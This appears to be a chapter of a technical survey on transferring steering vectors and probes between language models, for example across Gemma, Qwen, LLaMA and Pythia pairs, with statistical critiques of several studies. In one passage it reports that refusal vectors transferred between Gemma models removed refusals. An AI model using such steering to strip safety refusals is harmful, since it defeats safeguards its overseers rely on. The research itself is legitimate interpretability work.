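The simplest transfer copies the vector unchanged, which requires two models of equal width. There is no reason to expect this to work for separately trained models, as the rotated toy model showed. It can work when one model was produced by training the other further, because that training starts from the same coordinates. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders usually transfer between the base and chat versions of a model. A successful copy is therefore evidence that the later training left the direction largely in place, but not that independently trained models learn the same direction.

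The map can also be fitted to the models' token vectors. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, found that the token vectors of models in one family have similar positions relative to each other, even when the models differ in width. They fitted a linear map between the token vectors and used it to transfer steering vectors from one model to another. Fitting such a map requires no recorded states, but the map describes the geometry at the input or output of the network. The two models' states may relate differently at middle layers, where most steering takes place.

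### Stitching models of one family

Chen and colleagues fitted maps between the middle or later layers of a smaller and a larger model in each of three model families. They trained the maps in both directions together, with an extra penalty that encourages them to invert each other. They first tested the maps by stitching, which means running the early layers of the small model, mapping the result into the large model and letting the large model's later layers finish the computation. The table gives the average next-token loss (lower is better).

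| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small stitched into large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 to 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2, Small to Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2, 2 to 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the weaker model, which limits what the stitched model can do. This explains the GPT-2 result, where the stitched model is as good as the small one. In the other two pairs, the stitched model is clearly worse than either model alone, so the map must lose something the small model had. Mapping a state up and back down again reduced performance by less than 1% in all three pairs, but this is weak evidence that the models share features, because a map into a wider space can be reversible even if the large model can't use the mapped state.

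They then transferred steering vectors that make Gemma answer in another language. Each vector was the mean state on that language's tokens minus the mean state on English tokens. To steer, they set the state's coordinate along the vector to its average value for the language. They recomputed this average in the target model, so only the direction was transferred. The figures below are the shares of 163 prompts that the 9-billion-parameter model answered in the intended language. Without steering, this share was at most 1%.

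| Language | Target's own vector | Vector from the 2-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

Chen and colleagues tested 20 languages. In ten of them, the target model's own vector succeeded on at least 20% of prompts. Of these ten, only German and Spanish kept more than half of that effect with the transferred vector. For French, Italian, Portuguese and Dutch, the target's own vector hardly worked and the transferred vector did far better, so the ratio of the transferred effect to the target's own means little.

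Their summary measure clips the ratio to between 0 and 1, which obscures this. Latvian counts as a complete failure, although the target's own vector also failed. Romanian counts as a complete success, because the target's own vector never worked and the transferred one worked on about 1% of prompts.

Transfer worked better for languages that are common in OpenWebText, the mostly English web text on which Chen and colleagues fitted the map. The two models may represent rare languages differently, or the map may have been fitted on too little Greek or Czech text. The Greek results somewhat favour the second explanation. In the opposite direction, from the large model to the small one, the Greek vector worked on 48% of prompts, compared with 85% for the small model's own vector. If the models had incompatible representations of Greek, transfer should have been poor in both directions.

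Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because each prompt had chat markers around it, while the text used to fit the map had none. Some of these vectors also came from only about ten pairs of examples.

### The linear representation transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer a reason why such maps should exist. They hypothesise that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map connects their states at suitable layers. They propose that there is a universal space of features and that each model represents a projection of it. The map would first recover the universal features from the source model's state, then project them into the target model's space.

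Bello and colleagues derive an exact map from this hypothesis, but the map is exact only if the source model retains every feature that the target model uses. Suppose the universal space has three independent features, and the small model retains the first two while the large model retains all three. No map can recover the third feature from the small model's state. Without this condition, the hypothesis predicts that some directions transfer and others don't, as happened with the languages.

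As evidence for the shared space, they took the feature vectors of two autoencoders, one for each size of Gemma 2, and predicted one set from the other by linear regression. The remaining error had a length of about 114, much smaller than for random matrices. But if each of the 16,384 feature vectors has unit length, as is usual for these autoencoders, the whole set has a length of 128. Regressing it on the 3,584 columns of an unrelated matrix would leave an error of about

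$$128 \times \sqrt{1 - 3{,}584/16{,}384} = 113.$$

The reported error is therefore what we'd expect by chance. We wouldn't expect the regression to work either, because feature 17 in one autoencoder is unrelated to feature 17 in the other. The error for the random matrices could be larger simply because their entries were larger.

Bello and colleagues' steering tests are more relevant. They computed refusal vectors in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and mapped each vector into the other model. They report that the transferred vectors removed refusals as effectively as each model's own. This is encouraging, but they averaged only 15 samples at each steering strength and used layers where steering already worked in both models.

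Their larger test used multiple-choice questions about model behaviour. They steered the 9-billion-parameter model once with its own vector and once with the transferred one, and found a high correlation between the resulting log odds across questions. If neither vector had any effect, this correlation would be exactly 1, because both runs use the same model on the same questions. It stays high with steering because log odds vary much more between questions than steering changes them. To test transfer, they would have to correlate the changes in log odds from the unsteered run.

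They also added the map's offset to each transferred vector, although the offset cancels in the derivation above. If the mapped vector is $(0, 1)$ and the offset is $(3, 0)$, the sum has a cosine of only 0.32 with the mapped vector. A large offset would make all transferred vectors point in similar directions, regardless of concept.

Bello and colleagues note that Oozeer and colleagues, who independently studied the same question in 2025, mainly used a nonlinear map and had mixed or negative results with affine maps.

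### A reasoning direction carried from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) reports the largest jump in size between models. Its direction shortens a model's reasoning by making it less likely to stop and check its work. Vitenko built the direction in Qwen3-1.7B with a pair of trained models, one that describes a state in words and one that turns a description back into a state. At 35 points where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt, Vitenko edited the description to say that the solution would continue. The direction is the average difference between the states rebuilt from the edited and the original descriptions. Adding it at paragraph breaks cut the number of generated tokens by 30.2% on 400 mathematics problems.

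Vitenko then used ridge maps to transfer the direction to three larger Qwen3 models. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The table shows the percentage of tokens saved, so negative values mean longer answers. Values marked with an asterisk come from the questions used to tune the strength.

| Direction | 8B | 30B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction from the 1.7B model, mapped | 31.9 | 30.2 | 35.1 |
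| Mean difference computed in the larger model | 26.7 | 25.9 | not run |
| Mean difference from the 1.7B model, mapped | 22.0 | 30.6* | not run |
| Random direction from the 1.7B model, mapped | −6.6 | −7.2 | −3.5* |

The last row, the most important control in the study, shows that the map doesn't turn just any vector into one that shortens answers. The two rows above it show that an ordinary mean difference also transfers. In the 8B model, the transferred mean difference saved 82% as much as the one computed in that model. The 30.6% for the 30B model was measured on the tuning questions, where the main direction saved 42.4%, so it isn't comparable with the other figures in its column.

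The results are good evidence that the direction transfers, but the similar savings across sizes are not good evidence that its effect has the same size in each model. Vitenko tuned the strength separately for each model. Among the strengths that lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point and didn't cause too many runaway answers, he chose the one whose saving was closest to that of the 1.7B model. This tends to produce similar savings if the direction works at all. The tuning didn't match side effects across models, and on competition problems the accuracy of the three larger models fell by 3.2 to 5.6 points.

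The conditions also favoured transfer. All four models share a tokenizer, so Vitenko could pair their states token by token. Vitenko fitted the maps partly on the models' own reasoning, and recorded some of those states at the paragraph breaks where the steering takes place.

### Transfer between families

Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions between their LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models, which have different developers and tokenizers. They tested both the regularised probe and the mean difference, because the direction that best detects a concept within a model isn't the one that best steers the model. The table gives the share of the target model's own performance that each transferred direction kept.

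| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen to LLaMA | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

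Probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, and mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. The probe kept a larger share in 11 of the 12 cases.

Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to call a role "shared" if its ratio was at least 0.8 and "weakly shared" if it was below 0.5. By this rule, only the probe role was shared in one case (truthfulness from LLaMA to Gemma), and both the probe and steering roles were shared in two (sentiment from LLaMA to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen). The other nine cases were inconclusive because the steering ratio fell between the thresholds, so Sadeghi and Becker describe the difference between probes and steering as a tendency, not an established result.

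Even the tendency is weaker than the table suggests, because AUROC compresses differences near its maximum of 1. For Gaussian classes with equal spread, AUROC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $d'$ measures how far apart the classes are. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 that loses a third of its $d'$ still has an AUROC of 0.895, which is 84% of its original above-chance performance. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the original $d'$, and this share exceeded the steering ratio in 9 of the 12 cases, compared with 11 when performance was measured by AUROC.

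The result also depends on which steering direction is transferred. When Sadeghi and Becker used a direction between the probe and the mean difference ($\lambda = 10\tau$) in both source and target, the truthfulness ratio was close to 1 for three of the six pairs and 0.4 to 0.5 for the others.

A third concept, "unknown", gives some support to the tendency. They computed its direction on questions about obscure facts, and it makes a model more likely to say that it doesn't know the answer. Transferred probes kept 82% to 92% of their $d'$. Transferred steering vectors produced 30% to 79% of the increase in such answers that the target's own vector produced, measured on questions where the model had been wrong and uncertain. The probe ratio was higher for all six pairs, but the pairs are drawn from the same three models, so an oddity of one model affects four of them.

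### A poor fit on concept text

A transferred direction can lose its effect because the models differ or because the map is inaccurate. In these experiments, the maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's states on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Errors in the map may therefore account for part of the lost steering effect, as Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge.

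Ridge regression makes this likely for a concept that rarely comes up in neutral text. If two models have identical states, the correct map leaves every vector unchanged. But ridge regression multiplies a vector's component along each principal direction of the source's states by $s/(s + \alpha)$, where $s$ is the total squared variation along that direction in the neutral text. Suppose $\alpha = 10$, and $s$ is 100 along the first direction and 1 along the second. The factors are then 0.91 and 0.09, so a concept vector of $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0.91, 0.09)$, which is 39 degrees from the correct direction. Choosing $\alpha$ by the fit on new neutral text does little to prevent this, because a direction with so little variation hardly affects the fit.

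The measured fits give mixed support to this explanation. The maps explained less variance for truthfulness (13% to 26%) than for sentiment (23% to 47%), and truthfulness also lost more of its steering effect. Within truthfulness, however, LLaMA to Gemma had the best fit of the six pairs and the worst steering transfer. A map can fit well and still transfer steering poorly because explained variance mostly reflects the directions along which states vary most, and these need not include the concept.

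Refitting the map with unlabelled texts from the concept's domain added to the neutral ones could help separate the explanations. If the fit improves but the steering effect doesn't recover, the map is less likely to be the cause. Mapping the target's own direction to the source and back would also help. If it loses little in the round trip but the source's direction still works poorly, the models probably differ. This check isn't useful for maps trained to invert each other, like those of Chen and colleagues, because they are designed to pass it.

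Sadeghi and Becker built some of this caution into their rule. They would conclude that two models shared neither role only if the map fitted the concept texts at least 80% as well as it fitted neutral text. No map met this threshold, so their experiment couldn't have established that a concept was not shared.

### Controls for a transfer

A fitted map tends to send vectors towards directions along which the target model's states vary, so even an arbitrary source vector may land on a direction that affects the output. Random directions drawn directly in the target model don't test for this. The random vectors must be drawn in the source model and passed through the same map, as in Vitenko's study.

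Sadeghi and Becker didn't report this control for steering, but they did compute mean differences from shuffled labels, map them into the target model and measure their cosine with the target's own mean difference. The 95th percentile of these cosines was as high as 0.66 in one case, so a high cosine after mapping can be weak evidence of a shared concept. The correctly labelled directions exceeded this percentile in 10 of the 12 cases. In the other two, where sentiment was transferred into Gemma, their cosines were −0.17 and −0.02, yet they had 72% and 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own direction. Most of Gemma's mean difference for sentiment lies along directions that carry little information about sentiment, so a vector can have a low cosine with it and still steer sentiment. It is therefore necessary to measure the steering effect whether the cosine is high or low.

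A transfer experiment tests the choice of law only if the two laws give different results. Sadeghi and Becker found large differences in transfers involving Gemma. Probes carried into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of their above-chance performance under the probe law, but between −10% and 17% under the steering law. Gemma's mean differences, carried into the other models, had 62% to 81% of the target's own steering effect under the steering law, but almost none (−13% to 7%) under the probe law. The choice mattered less between LLaMA and Qwen, so a study of those two models alone might have missed the distinction.

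An **orthogonal map** can rotate and reflect states but can't stretch them, so it doesn't shrink rare directions and both laws give the same vector. If a direction transfers just as well through it, the two models represent the concept similarly up to rotation, which is a stronger finding than correspondence through an arbitrary matrix. In 10 of the 12 cases, the orthogonal map carried probes about as well as the ridge map. It did worse in the other two, where sentiment probes going into Gemma kept 57% and 76%. Sadeghi and Becker didn't steer with this map. Doing so would show whether the ridge map's uneven stretching causes some of the lost effect.

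When a transferred steering vector works and these controls fail, both models have directions for the concept that correspond on ordinary text. This result shows more than re-extraction does, because the map was fitted without labels for the concept, but it doesn't show that later layers use the direction in the same way in both models. A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the map may be poor, the layers may not match, or the target model may have no working direction at that site. That last possibility is why the target's own direction has to be tested first.

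### Training the alignment on its causal effect

Model Alignment Search, a method developed by Satchel Grant, avoids the problem of fitting the whole state. It extends distributed alignment search to two networks. Each network gets its own invertible matrix, $Q_A$ or $Q_B$, which rewrites its state in new coordinates. The experimenter runs A on one input and B on another, and replaces the first $k$ of B's new coordinates with A's:

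$$h_B' = Q_B^{-1}\big[(Q_A h_A)_{1\ldots k},\ (Q_B h_B)_{k+1\ldots d_B}\big].$$

B then finishes its computation from $h_B'$. With both networks frozen, training adjusts the two matrices until B gives the output it should give with A's value of the variable. For example, if A has counted five items and B has counted two, B should continue as if it had counted five. Grant used the method to transfer such a count between networks trained from different random seeds.

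Model Alignment Search only has to match the $k$ coordinates that matter for the behaviour, whereas a ridge map mostly fits the parts of the state that vary most across the text. Model Alignment Search could therefore find a correspondence that a map fitted on neutral text misses.

It also has the weaknesses of trained interventions, so the experimenter should compare the result with those from patching in B's whole state from another run of B and from running the same search on a network with random weights.

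A more fundamental problem is that the alignment is trained on the same variable whose correspondence is being tested. If A and B each store a count along a line, some linear map will always translate one into the other, even if the two networks came to represent the count in very different ways. Success shows that both models contain the variable in a form that B can use after a linear translation. A stricter test would train the alignment on counts from 1 to 10 and test it on counts from 11 to 20, or train it on one concept and test it on another. A map fitted on neutral text passes a version of this test whenever it transfers a concept successfully, because the concept was not used to fit the map.
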